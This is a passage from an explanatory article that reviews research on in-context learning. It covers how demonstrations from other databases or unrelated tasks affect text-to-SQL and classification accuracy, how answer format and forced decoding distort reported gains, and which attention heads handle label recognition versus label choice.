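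Question: Which Italian restaurants are cheap?
select name from restaurant where cuisine = 'IT' and price = 1;
```

The library example has almost the same structure as the correct query. It joins two tables on a shared identifier, filters the rows before grouping them, and counts the rows in each group. But a model that copies this structure and fills it with words from the question will write a query that searches for a cuisine of 'Thai' and a price of 'cheap'. That query runs without an error but returns nothing. The library example encourages this mistake because the library database happens to store the same word, "overdue", that appears in the library question.

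The restaurant example has no join or grouping, so it shows little about how to build the query. It does show that the database stores cuisines as codes and uses 1 to mean cheap. A model that can already write SQL can work out the rest.

Many prompts also list a few sample values from each column. The values 'IT', 'FR' and 'TH' would show that a query should write "Thai" as 'TH', but the values 1, 2 and 3 would not show whether 1 means the cheapest or the most expensive.

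Such mismatches are common in real data. *BIRD-History* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a football database where "2016 season" corresponds to the value "2015/2016". *LLMSQL* (Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues, 2025) checked WikiSQL, an older collection of about 80,000 questions on Wikipedia tables, and found that 41% of its reference queries returned nothing because their capitalization didn't match the tables. For example, one query looked for "twins" where the table had "Twins".

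### Same database or another database

Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023), in *How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL*, compared zero-shot prompts with both kinds of demonstration. The test items were 1,034 questions about 20 databases from Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL dataset. They drew the same-database demonstrations at random, leaving out any whose query had the same template as the test item's, so the model couldn't succeed by copying a query and changing one value. The other-database demonstrations all came from a single database in Spider's training set, and its schema went into the prompt with them. These are the results with the best of their schema layouts, which showed three sample values for each column:

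| Execution accuracy | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, same database | 75.7 | 74.1 | 77.9 | 80.7 | 82.5 |
| Codex, another database | 75.7 | 74.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| ChatGPT, same database | 73.6 | 73.8 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 81.4 |

A single demonstration, whether from the same database or another, slightly lowered Codex's accuracy. Adding more from the same database kept helping, but adding more than four from another database barely helped. The share of the same-database gain that demonstrations from another database recovered therefore fell from 36% with four demonstrations to 12% with 16. With 16, they raised accuracy by 0.8 points, or about eight questions.

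Testing with examples from only one other database probably understates how much such examples can help. Chang and Fosler-Lussier found that adding examples from more databases raised accuracy at first, but accuracy dropped sharply once the prompt passed about 5,500 tokens. With a version of ChatGPT that accepts longer prompts, the decline began at about 11,000 tokens. Both points are around 70% of the longest prompt each model accepts.

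Varying the schema layout gave some idea of what the models learned from the same-database examples. Telling Codex which columns link the tables improved accuracy by 1.3 points without demonstrations, but made no difference with 16 same-database demonstrations, presumably because their joins already showed the links. Including sample values improved accuracy by 2.6 points without demonstrations and by 1.2 points with 16. For ChatGPT, the benefit stayed at 1.9 points. The demonstrations didn't fully replace the sample values, probably because 16 queries mention only a small fraction of the values in a database.

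### Queries, questions and pairing

In a second study, *Selective Demonstrations for Cross-domain Text-to-SQL*, Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023) asked which part of a same-database demonstration helps the model. They used Codex again, with Spider and a harder dataset, KaggleDBQA, which has 272 questions about eight databases. One of these databases holds school finances in columns with names such as "c14" and "c25". The prompt included notes explaining that "c14" is a federal grant under one education law and "c25" is money for child nutrition.

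Even with such notes, Codex scored only 26.8% on KaggleDBQA without demonstrations, compared with 75.7% on Spider. Thirty random demonstrations from the same database raised this to 71.7% on KaggleDBQA and 84.6% on Spider. They then replaced one part of the demonstrations at a time:

| Demonstrations | What remains of the originals | Effect on Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from other databases | The task and the SQL language | A smaller gain that soon levels off |
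| Questions and queries shuffled | Both, but wrongly paired | Much worse than with the correct pairs |
| Real questions with Codex's own zero-shot queries | The questions | Some gain on Spider, none on KaggleDBQA |
| Real queries with questions that Codex wrote for them | The queries | A large gain on both, growing with more examples |

Chang and Fosler-Lussier conclude that the queries matter most. They show which tables, columns and calculations people use with this database, and the original questions add comparatively little.

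The third row of the table is meant to isolate the effect of the questions, but it also adds wrong answers. On KaggleDBQA, nearly three in four of the queries that Codex writes without demonstrations are wrong, so the prompt mostly pairs real questions with wrong queries. On Spider, only about one in four is wrong, which might be the whole reason the questions seemed useful there.

The last row doesn't isolate the queries either, because Codex wrote each question to fit its query and most of the pairs still matched. Showing the queries without questions would have been a stricter test. The result does establish that the demonstrations don't need a person's wording, though there may be exceptions where the wording carries information. For the restaurant query, Codex might write a question asking for restaurants "with a price of 1", which would lose the link between 1 and "cheap".

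The shuffled pairs had a very different effect from Min and colleagues' random labels, which usually lowered scores by only a few points because the model had already learned what the label words meant. Putting a query about library branches under a question about overdue fines doesn't show the model that its answer should relate to the question, and there is no short list of permitted answers to choose from. Codex had to use the pairing of questions and queries, although it may have used it only to recognise that each query should answer the question above it.

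### Mixing foreign and synthetic demonstrations

If the queries matter most, invented queries for the test database might work nearly as well as real ones. Chang and Fosler-Lussier used this idea to build ODIS, a method that doesn't need a person to write queries for the new database. A program takes query templates from Spider's training databases and fills them with columns and values from the test database. Codex writes a question for each query, then translates the question back into SQL. The program keeps the question and original query only if the original and translated queries return the same result.

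Codex first drafts a query for the test question without demonstrations. To choose demonstrations, the program compares this draft with the queries Codex wrote for the training questions, also without demonstrations, and selects 20 examples from four other databases where the queries were most similar to the draft. It adds five synthetic examples that together cover as many of the draft's keywords, tables and columns as possible. Codex then answers the test question again with these demonstrations.

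| Codex's demonstrations | Spider | KaggleDBQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 26.8 |
| Other databases, random | 78.7 | 38.0 |
| Other databases, similar queries | 82.1 | 53.3 |
| Synthetic, test database | 81.5 | 45.2 |
| Similar queries and synthetic together (ODIS) | 85.2 | 54.8 |
| Real, test database, chosen like the synthetic ones | 82.4 | 52.9 |
| 30 real ones, test database, random | 84.6 | 71.7 |

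ODIS beat the best earlier methods by 1.1 points on Spider and 11.8 on KaggleDBQA. With only examples from other databases, it beat the earlier record on KaggleDBQA by 10.3 points, and adding synthetic examples gained just 1.5 more, or about four questions. The synthetic examples helped ChatGPT more, raising its KaggleDBQA score from 45.6% to 52.9% when the prompt had both kinds.

Examples from other databases can help a surprising amount when their queries resemble the correct one. On KaggleDBQA, such examples raised accuracy by 26.5 points, more than twice the gain from random examples. Choosing examples by the similarity of their questions raised it by only 15.8 points. The method works even though the draft query it starts from is usually wrong, perhaps because a draft can have the right structure but the wrong columns. Replacing the draft with the reference query raised accuracy by only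 another 2.9 points.

Spider and KaggleDBQA also test different kinds of transfer. All the foreign examples came from Spider's training set, so the Spider test used different databases but kept the same dataset conventions, while the KaggleDBQA test also changed the dataset. Random foreign examples recovered 34% of the gain from 30 same-database demonstrations on Spider and 25% on KaggleDBQA, and well-chosen ones recovered 72% and 59%.

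These shares depend heavily on the comparison. Real examples from the test database, chosen in the same way as the synthetic ones, gave scores of 82.4% and 52.9%, almost the same as the well-chosen foreign examples. Measured against these scores, the foreign examples recovered roughly the whole gain. But the prompt had about four times as many foreign examples as real ones, and the score with 30 real examples shows that examples from KaggleDBQA's databases could improve results much further.

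The quality of the synthetic queries also mattered. With synthetic examples alone, accuracy on KaggleDBQA fell from 45.2% to 33.8% when the queries came from an older generator that chose columns with less regard for whether they belonged together. Random combinations of columns mostly repeat what is already in the schema, without the information a realistic query gives about how people use the database.

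### Foreign demonstrations in 2025

Models released since Codex and the 2023 version of ChatGPT seem to gain less from examples drawn from other databases. In *Is Long Context All You Need?*, Chung, Kakkar and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 100 examples for questions from BIRD, a harder dataset than Spider. A program chose the examples with the most similar questions from BIRD's training databases. Accuracy was 61.6% with no examples, 63.2% with five and 62.5% with 100, differences small enough to be variation between runs.

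Other results in the study suggest that Gemini already had the knowledge these examples offered. Passages from the SQL software's documentation also didn't help on BIRD, but BIRD's hints raised accuracy from 43.9% to 60.2%. One hint, for instance, explains that a non-chartered school has a 0 in the "Charter" column. Most of the errors were queries that ran but answered the wrong question. On KaggleDBQA, where the training and test questions cover the same domains, five demonstrations raised accuracy from 57.8% to 65.4%.

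When Chung and colleagues gave Gemini the test question and its correct query as the only example in the prompt, its accuracy on BIRD was 78.7%, although copying the query would have given 100%. So a low score with examples from other databases doesn't always mean that the examples lacked the necessary information.

Choosing examples by how closely their questions resemble the new one may also have been a mistake. *Integrating Reasoning and Generalization in Text-to-SQL via Self-Enhanced Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked at 100 cases with a single example chosen this way. In about 70, the example's query followed a different logic from the one the question needed. Several studies, including ODIS and *Bridging the Gap* (2025), favour choosing examples with similar queries instead. *Bridging the Gap* also reports that an example on the same subject helps little when its database is different, and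 that accuracy for the model GLM-4 peaked at three examples.

Examples about unrelated tables can still help smaller models a great deal. Pihulski and colleagues corrected WikiSQL and tested nine models on it, using demonstrations about invented tables, such as one of mobile phones. Every prompt included detailed rules for the query and a sample row from the real table.

| Model | No demonstrations | One | Five |
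|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 20.6% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 24.7% | 57.2% | 62.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.3% | 67.1% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 77.3% | 79.9% | 83.5% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 85.5% | 85.6% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88.4% | 88.3% | 86.6% |

One example like the phone one added 33 points to Qwen's score and four more added none, even though such examples contain no information about the values in a Wikipedia table. Qwen seems to have learned a style of query more than the task. Many models had written needlessly complicated queries, with nested parts and functions that the database software didn't support, and the examples showed that a single plain line was enough.

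Part of the gain may come from the scoring. The scoring program cut every output off after 256 tokens, so a model that wrote a long explanation first might never have reached its query. The extra text did no harm in itself, because the program accepted an answer if any of the first ten queries in the output was right. *SQLoom* (2026) reports the same problem on Spider, where most failures of reasoning models in a zero-shot test had no final query within the length limit. The five-example results also come from the full dataset and the others from 1,000 questions, so the small decline for DeepSeek R1 may only reflect the different sets of questions.

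Demonstrations can also teach a procedure that has little to do with any database. *Pi-SQL* (2025) removed the examples from several published text-to-SQL systems and tested them on BIRD. CHESS lost 24.0 points and TA-SQL lost 18.6, while others were fairly stable. *Pi-SQL* attributes the two large losses to the elaborate rules these systems make the model follow, which it cannot interpret without seeing them applied. If this is right, the losses do not show that the model needed examples to write SQL.

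### Query histories in 2026

Much of the recent work takes its examples from the database's own past queries instead of from other databases. Zhou and colleagues argue that examples from other databases cannot capture conventions such as the football seasons, however similar their structure. Wang, Pei and colleagues (*MEM-SQL*, November 2026) measured how much past queries help. They wrote 1,600 new requests based on 823 verified queries, and gave six models either no past queries or a selection of the old questions and queries as demonstrations. The last column shows their own method, which stores whole queries, reusable parts and column meanings separately.

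| Execution accuracy | No history | Past queries as demonstrations | MEM-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.1% | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36.1% | 42.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.2% | 45.5% | 51.0% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 35.2% | 39.0% | 48.9% |

Current models still benefit from same-database examples, by about 4 to 10 points for the models in the table. The size of the benefit depends partly on the test's design, because every request reuses something from the history. Some requests are old questions in new words, which are much easier to answer from an example than ordinary new questions. Requests that combined material from several old queries remained hard, with 29.7% accuracy compared with 56.7% for the rest. Wang and colleagues didn't include demonstrations from other databases, so the recovered share can't be calculated for these models. Given the results for Gemini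 1.5 Pro and o4-mini, it would probably be small.

A new database has no query history to draw on, so *Generating Query Context for Relational Databases* (2026) generates questions and queries for it, much as ODIS did. Synthetic examples added only about one point on BIRD in Chung and colleagues' full system. They helped with simple and moderate questions but slightly hurt the most difficult ones, which need more complicated queries than the generator tends to write.

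A model can also look at the data for itself. In *SDE-SQL* (Xie, Dai and Jiang, 2025), it runs small exploratory queries before writing the final one, without any demonstrations. This improved Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on BIRD by 8% relative to a plain prompt. In the restaurant guide, one such query would list the cuisine codes, including 'TH'. The model would need a luckier guess or an example to find out that a price of 1 means cheap.

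## One example from an unrelated task

In text-to-SQL, examples from other databases at least showed the model the language it had to write. *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks* (Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) tested examples that may share neither the subject nor the type of answer with the test item, such as a news story labelled "business" before a question from a medical exam. The tests used two base models, LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-2 13B, and text-davinci-003, which the paper calls GPT-3.5.

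Their examples came from ten source tasks:

| Source tasks | Answer |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science), CommonsenseQA, RACE (school English exams) | A letter |
| BoolQ (questions on a passage) | "True" or "False" |
| AG News (news topics), SST2 (sentiment of film reviews), MNLI, QQP | A label from a short list |
| Part-of-speech tagging, finding names in text | A tag for every word |

Four of the five target tasks are multiple choice. ARC-Challenge and SciQ contain science questions, and MedMCQA contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams, all with four options. Social-i-QA contains questions about social situations, with three options. The fifth target task, Financial Phrasebank, is to classify sentences of financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Each target task had 500 test items, chosen so that every label was the right answer about equally often.

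Each prompt held a single demonstration. A program searched up to 10,000 items from the source task for the one closest in meaning to the test item. Because the two tasks differ, a written definition introduced each of them. This is the layout, with invented content and shortened definitions:

```
Definition: Label the news item "sports", "business", "technology" or "world".
Sentence: Shares in the brewer fell 4% after a wet summer.
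Label: business
Definition: Label the financial news sentence "negative", "positive" or "neutral".
Sentence: The brewer's net profit doubled to EUR 6.8 million.
Label:
```

The zero-shot prompt contained only the second definition and the test item. These are the averages over the five targets:

| Model | Zero-shot | One source example, mean of ten sources | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
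| LLaMA-2 7B | 18.4% | 38.1% | 19.7 | 107% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 47.5% | 56.4% | 8.8 | 18.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.8% | 72.0% | 2.3 | 3.2% |

Chatterjee and colleagues report relative gains and conclude that examples from a different task can greatly improve models' performance on a new one. But a low zero-shot score inflates the relative gain, and LLaMA-2 7B's was suspiciously low.

### Scores below chance

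Without an example, LLaMA-2 7B scored 4.6% on ARC-Challenge, 4.2% on MedMCQA and 8.0% on SciQ. Guessing among four options, or answering "A" every time, would score about 25%. The model probably scored lower because most of its outputs weren't a letter that the scoring program could read. If all of them had been readable, it could have scored 4.6% only by recognising the right letter and avoiding it. If the readable answers were right a quarter of the time, only about 18% of the outputs on ARC-Challenge and 17% on MedMCQA were readable.

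A score far below chance rules out ordinary guessing, but a score near chance is harder to interpret. *MHGraphBench* (2026), a test of mental-health knowledge that requires single-letter answers, notes that a weak model's 50% on a two-option task could come from weak reasoning, a preference for one answer or failure to follow the instructions.

One example from AG News raised LLaMA-2 7B to 33.6% on ARC-Challenge and 26.8% on MedMCQA. The example could have shown the model that a short answer comes straight after the input. It can't have shown that the answer is a letter, since its label was a word such as "business", but the test question listed the letters.

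If the example made every answer readable and the model guessed at random, it would score 25%. Readable output alone would then account for 20.4 of the 29.0 points gained on ARC-Challenge (70%) and 20.8 of the 22.6 gained on MedMCQA (92%). If the model could already answer some questions correctly, readable output would account for more of the gain.

### Forcing a permitted answer

In an appendix, Chatterjee and colleagues repeated the LLaMA-2 experiments with forced decoding, so every answer was readable. Without any example, LLaMA-2 7B then scored 38.8% on ARC-Challenge and 26.0% on MedMCQA. Making the answers readable therefore raised the scores by 34.2 and 21.8 points. This gain was larger than the gain from the AG News example on ARC-Challenge, and only 0.8 points (four questions) smaller on MedMCQA.

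With forced decoding, LLaMA-2 7B averaged 41.6% over the five targets without an example and 41.3% with one, so the 107% gain disappears. LLaMA-2 13B rose from 58.2% to 60.6%, about a quarter of its original gain in percentage points.

Chatterjee and colleagues note that forced decoding greatly improves the zero-shot scores, but their main results come from letting the model write freely. To check whether a shared format explains the gains, they look only at five source tasks unlike any of the targets (BoolQ, MNLI, QQP and the two tagging tasks). Examples from these tasks still raised LLaMA-2 7B's average by 80.5%. But an unrelated example can also show the model that a short answer comes next, and with forced decoding the same five sources lowered the average from 41.6% to 39.2%.

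Separating the sources by format gives a clearer picture. These are LLaMA-2 7B's averages on the four multiple-choice targets:

| Example in the prompt | Free writing | Forced decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 42.9% |
| From a source with lettered options (three sources) | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| From any other source (seven sources) | 34.3% | 34.6% |

With an example of either kind, forcing a permitted answer made almost no difference, so the model was probably already writing letters nearly every time. The examples without lettered options look very helpful in the free-writing column because they got the model to answer in the right format, but in the forced column they made it about eight points worse at choosing the answer. In the worst case, an example from QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, lowered accuracy on SciQ from 59.6% to 27.2%.

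The examples with lettered options added 3.5 points even with forced decoding. This gain can't come from readability, but it could come from the familiar layout or from the task, since all three sources involve answering questions and ARC-Easy is an easier version of ARC-Challenge. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could rewrite the source questions without letters or add lettered options to a task that isn't question answering.

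The low zero-shot scores also distort the share of the gain that the source examples recover. One example from the target task gave LLaMA-2 7B an average of 45.2%, so the source examples appear to recover 73% of the gain from a target example. But 45.2% is less than four points above the zero-shot score with forced decoding, so most of the gain from the target example probably came from format as well.

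### The exception of financial sentiment

Financial Phrasebank is the one target where examples clearly helped with forced decoding. On average over the ten sources, they raised LLaMA-2 7B from 36.3% to 53.9% and LLaMA-2 13B from 62.1% to 72.8%. GPT-3.5's gain in free writing also came entirely from this dataset, where it rose from 57.5% to 73.4%. It fell by about a point on the other four.

With forced decoding, LLaMA-2 7B scored 53.1% when given film reviews from SST2, the only source task about sentiment. That is about the same as with examples of finding names (53.5%) and well below AG News (63.3%) and MNLI (62.9%). If the examples had taught the model to judge sentiment, SST2 should have helped most. Its examples may have been at a disadvantage because SST2 has no "neutral" label, but it's hard to see what finding names could teach about sentiment.

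A simpler explanation is that the example changed the model's preference among the labels. With three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same one scores 33.3%, and LLaMA-2 7B's 36.3% is close to that. Almost any text before the question might have weakened a preference for one label and let the model use an ability it already had. Chatterjee and colleagues don't report how often the model gave each label, so this is a guess.

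When given one labelled sentence from Financial Phrasebank itself, LLaMA-2 7B scored exactly 33.3%, which suggests that it repeated that sentence's label every time. The recovered share is meaningless here because the target example did not improve the score.

### Copying the source task's labels

In free writing, an example of finding names reduced LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy on Financial Phrasebank from 34.1% to 0.4%, and an example of part-of-speech tagging reduced it to 1.4%. With forced decoding, the same prompts gave accuracies of 53.5% and 50.5%. The model had become better at choosing among the three sentiment labels, but it almost never wrote one in free writing.

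After a sentence tagged with parts of speech, LLaMA-2 13B answered a question about sentiment with "NNP CD NNP CD", the tags for proper nouns and numbers. After a sentence in which every word was tagged "O", for "not part of a name", it wrote a row of Ns. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that N stands for "neutral", the correct answer. But the source definition also includes an instruction to mark such words as "None", so the N may have had nothing to do with sentiment. Either way, the model copied the format of a tag for every word and did not follow the second definition, which listed the permitted answers.

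Tagging examples didn't cause this collapse on the multiple-choice targets. LLaMA-2 7B scored about 34% on ARC-Challenge with either kind of tagging example. The field names may be why. The tagging tasks and Financial Phrasebank both use "Sentence" and "Label", while the multiple-choice prompts use "Question" and "Answer", so a tag would have been a less natural continuation. Field names can't be the only reason, because a CommonsenseQA example, which also uses "Question" and "Answer", reduced accuracy on Financial Phrasebank to 14.6%.

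The tags affected larger models somewhat less. LLaMA-2 13B's score fell from 65.4% to 13.2% after a name-finding example and to 2.2% after a part-of-speech one. GPT-3.5's score fell only from 57.5% to 50.3% after the part-of-speech example and improved after the name-finding one. Instruction tuning helped less than one might expect. The chat version of LLaMA-2 7B scored 79.6% on Financial Phrasebank without an example and 12.2% after a name-finding example.

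Over all 50 pairs of tasks, a source example lowered the chat model's average from 54.0% to 49.5%, although Chatterjee and colleagues describe this as a smaller gain than the base model's. Only the three sources with lettered options helped on average. Without examples, the chat model already followed the answer format much better than the base model did, so it had less to gain from seeing one.

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, found similar losses in conversations. They placed six correctly answered requests for one task before a question from another. After six summaries, accuracy on multiple-choice algebra fell by 8% for GPT-4, 19% for the LLaMA-2 7B chat model and 23% for Mistral 7B, compared with having no history. But six film reviews raised Mistral's accuracy by 12%, and when the final question was about a film review, most changes were under 3%. They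 don't separate unreadable answers from wrong ones, so we can't tell whether the models lost accuracy by answering in the wrong format or by getting the algebra wrong.

A model can also copy a label that the target task permits, which is harder to notice. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) call this the copying effect in *Z-ICL*. They put the test item among the demonstrations, sometimes with the wrong label. GPT-J repeated the wrong label 74% of the time and GPT-NeoX 82%. When they replaced the permitted labels in their demonstrations with synonyms and used sentences less similar to the test item, GPT-J's average accuracy on six datasets rose from 58.5% to 65.8%, even though the labels were random.

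Chatterjee and colleagues give one possible case of the copying effect. The example question asks which object is a satellite that reflects light, and its answer is D, the Moon. The test question asks which set contains only objects that shine by reflected light, and the model wrongly answers D. A model guessing would choose D a quarter of the time, so a single case is weak evidence. But copying a letter from one question to another is no way to solve the task, and choosing very similar examples would make it more likely.

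### Similarity, labels, definitions and more examples

Several other tests by Chatterjee and colleagues might suggest that more than format carries over. In one, they chose the source examples at random instead of by similarity. LLaMA-2 7B's average over the 25 pairs they tested fell from about 39% to 16%, slightly below its average without any example. A randomly chosen CommonsenseQA question has the same format as one chosen by similarity, so the example's format can't be the only thing that matters.

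However, random CommonsenseQA examples gave exactly 0% on all four multiple-choice targets, in all three runs. Guessing would have given at least 25%, so the outputs must have been almost entirely unreadable, perhaps because of a fault in the prompts or the scoring. Similar examples may therefore have helped the model apply the format, but the test doesn't show that they helped it answer the questions. Where random examples produced readable answers, similar ones had a smaller advantage or none. On MedMCQA, random MNLI examples gave 25.1% and similar ones 23.0%.

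In another test, both LLaMA-2 models scored at chance when given random labels. On SciQ, LLaMA-2 13B scored 84.8% with one correctly labelled example and 25.1% with one randomly labelled example. That drop is far larger than the one Min and colleagues found with random labels within one task. The answers must have been readable, because unreadable ones would have put the score well below 25%. A readable format therefore wasn't enough for accuracy. But the examples seem to have come from the target task, so the test doesn't show whether correct labels matter in a source example. A model that repeated the one label it had seen would also score at chance.

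Removing the source task's definition lowered the average from 38.1% to 33.8% for LLaMA-2 7B and from 56.4% to 51.6% for LLaMA-2 13B. Nearly all of the loss was on Financial Phrasebank and MedMCQA. On MedMCQA, LLaMA-2 7B fell from 27.3% to 17.1%, which is below chance and again suggests unreadable answers. The definition may help by showing how an instruction relates to the answer after it. A single example shows only one label, and the definition lists the others. This fits Long and colleagues' finding that demonstrations with the same label are less effective at keeping a model to the permitted labels and their wording.

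Adding more examples from the source task usually made no difference or lowered accuracy. We would expect this if the example mainly shows that a short answer comes next, since one example is enough for that. ARC-Challenge is the most interesting exception. With one ARC-Easy example, LLaMA-2 13B scored 59.2% in free writing and 58.8% with forced decoding, so its answers were already readable. With four examples it scored 66.4%, and the extra seven points must have come from something other than more readable answers. But ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain the same kind of question, so this is evidence of transfer between datasets, not between tasks.

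LLaMA-2 13B's accuracy on Social-i-QA fell from 63.7% with one RACE example to 49.3% with four. RACE has a fourth option, D, that Social-i-QA lacks, and seeing it several times may have led the model to choose it. *Task-Related In-Context Learning* also reports that ordinary few-shot prompting often becomes ineffective when the source and target have different labels.

The best evidence for format in free writing comes from a method that Chatterjee and colleagues propose for tasks without labelled data. A model labels eight items from the target task, and these become the demonstrations. They compared labels the model had produced zero-shot, labels it had produced with the help of source examples, and correct labels:

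| Accuracy with eight target items as demonstrations | Zero-shot labels | Labels made with source examples | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, SciQ | 3.3% | 64.6% | 67.7% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, MedMCQA | 21.0% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| LLaMA-2 13B, MedMCQA | 2.6% | 39.4% | 38.2% |

On MedMCQA, the labels that LLaMA-2 7B made with source examples worked as well as correct ones, even though most were probably wrong, since the model answered only about 30% of such questions correctly. The zero-shot labels sometimes hurt performance badly, presumably because many of them weren't letters and the model imitated them. For these prompts, the form of the labels mattered much more than their correctness.

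### Newer models

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Cross-Task Examples to In-Task Prompts*, repeated the experiment with two newer models, using one source task for each target:

| Target | LLaMA-3 8B, no example | LLaMA-3 8B, one source example | GPT-4o, no example | GPT-4o, one source example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 6.4% | 80.0% | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| MedMCQA | 3.2% | 57.6% | 73.2% | 73.8% |
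| SciQ | 2.4% | 90.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Social-i-QA | 4.8% | 72.8% | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| Financial Phrasebank | 73.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% | 86.3% |

LLaMA-3 8B's average rose by more than 300%, about three times the relative gain of LLaMA-2 7B. It can't have learned medicine from one CommonsenseQA question about everyday life. LLaMA-3 knew more than LLaMA-2, but its zero-shot answers on the multiple-choice tasks were just as unreadable, so fixing the format uncovered more correct answers. On these four tasks, the source examples produced 97% to 100% of the gain from one similar example of the target task. This would look like almost perfect transfer to a reader who didn't know that the zero-shot scores are far below chance.

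GPT-4o had no such problem with the format and gained almost nothing on the multiple-choice tasks. But on Financial Phrasebank, one AG News example added 14.7 points, while one example from the dataset itself added 25.2. The Financial Phrasebank example may have helped more because the annotators judged each sentence by its likely effect on the share price, a convention that an AG News label such as "business" doesn't convey. Chen and colleagues didn't use forced decoding or report how often GPT-4o gave each label. Counting its "neutral" answers with and without the AG News example would help show whether the example did more than change the model's bias among the three labels.

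## What the examples change inside the model

The experiments described so far compared models' answers. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also look at how the examples change its internal calculations.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt, and each layer adds to these hidden states. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 1,024 heads. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's hidden state with a vector for each word in its vocabulary, and the best matches become the most probable next words. Because each head adds its output to the hidden state, researchers can record that output, copy it into another run or remove it. Removing a component to see what changes is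 called ablation.

### Heads for the label set and heads for the choice

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads behind the two abilities that Pan and colleagues had separated by changing labels. They tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven classification datasets, with eight demonstrations in each prompt. They define recognition more narrowly than Pan and colleagues do, counting a task as recognised if the model's answer is one of the label words in the demonstrations.

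They score each head by its output a at the last token of the prompt. If u_y is the vocabulary vector for label y, and P(a) is the part of a that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors, then

recognition score = |P(a)|

learning score = (average over wrong labels y of a · (u_correct - u_y)) / |P(a)|.

This example uses two invented heads and a favourable restaurant review. For simplicity, the vectors for "positive" and "negative" have length 1 and are at right angles.

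| | Effect on "positive" | Effect on "negative" | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +3 | +3 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Head B | +1 | -1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Head A makes both label words more likely without favouring either, while Head B favours the right one. A high recognition score doesn't prove that a head helps, because a head that lowered both words by 3 would also score 4.2.

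Removing the heads is a better test. When Yang and colleagues removed the 3% of heads with the highest recognition scores (about 30 in Llama 3 8B), the share of answers in the label set fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Accuracy can't exceed that share, so it also fell sharply. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of answers in the label set by only about 10%, so the model still usually answered with a label but chose the wrong one more often.

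The share of permitted answers is nearly the same as format compliance, so low accuracy after removing the recognition heads doesn't show that the model can no longer judge the reviews. Forced decoding would help test whether it still can.

The order of the layers suggests that the judgement of which label is correct might survive. The correct label ranks above the wrong ones after only a few layers, but the label words as a group rank above unrelated words only much later. Accordingly, the learning heads are in earlier layers than the recognition heads.

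Ablation results also depend on which heads a researcher groups together. Wang (2026) found in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* that some heads involved in few-shot tasks support the correct answer and others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in three small models, each tested on two families of rules. Removing both kinds together might barely change accuracy, which could make heads with strong opposite effects look unimportant.

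### Whether the learning heads learn

A head that favours the correct label gets a higher learning score, even if it relies only on what the model learned about reviews in pretraining and takes nothing from the demonstrations. The top learning heads do draw mostly on the test item, while the recognition heads draw more on the demonstrations' labels.

When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of each text in the demonstrations, so that "I like it" became "tkl iieI", removing the learning heads had little effect. When they instead replaced the labels with digits, removing these heads did about as much damage as with ordinary labels. The model can hardly know that 1 stands for a good review except from the demonstrations, so the heads must have been using the pairing of texts and labels at least in part.

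A test with flipped labels is harder to interpret. Removing the learning heads raised accuracy, but how to read this result depends on which answers counted as correct. If the flipped labels counted as correct, the heads had been pushing the model towards the labels' ordinary meanings, which would make them partly a store of prior knowledge. If the ordinary labels did, the heads had been making the model follow the flipped demonstrations, which would count as learning in Pan and colleagues' sense.

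### A label set is not quite a format

The recognition heads seem to respond to what the labels mean as well as which words they are. On the film reviews of SST-2, removing heads found with the labels "positive" and "negative" still hurt performance when the labels were "favourable" and "unfavourable". When the labels became digits, removing the recognition heads that mattered for the ordinary labels had little effect, so these heads don't simply promote whatever labels the prompt contains. Label words are part of the format, but their meaning also tells the model something about the task, so the recognition heads are probably not just format heads.

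Some of the same heads also matter for quite different labels. Yang and colleagues identified recognition heads on SST-2, then tested the models without those heads on the other six datasets. In the three Llama models, accuracy fell to nearly zero on another set of film reviews and on two inference datasets, RTE and CB. It fell less on SNLI, although SNLI has the same three answers as CB (true, maybe and false). In Yi-34B, accuracy fell sharply on SNLI but not on the other film reviews. Neither a shared task nor shared label words fully predicts which datasets depend on the same heads.

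The learning heads varied much more from one dataset to another. Every prompt in these experiments, including those for the test with SST-2's heads, took its demonstrations and its test item from the same dataset. The results show that models reuse components, but not that a demonstration from one dataset helps with another. They therefore don't establish that a model carries recognition across datasets and has to learn the rest again.

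The distinction may still explain why LLaMA-2 7B wrote almost no sentiment labels after an example of finding names, yet could choose among them with forced decoding. Perhaps the example directed the recognition heads towards tags without impairing the model's ability to choose between sentiment labels. Researchers could check this by measuring both kinds of head with demonstrations from another task.

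### Function vectors

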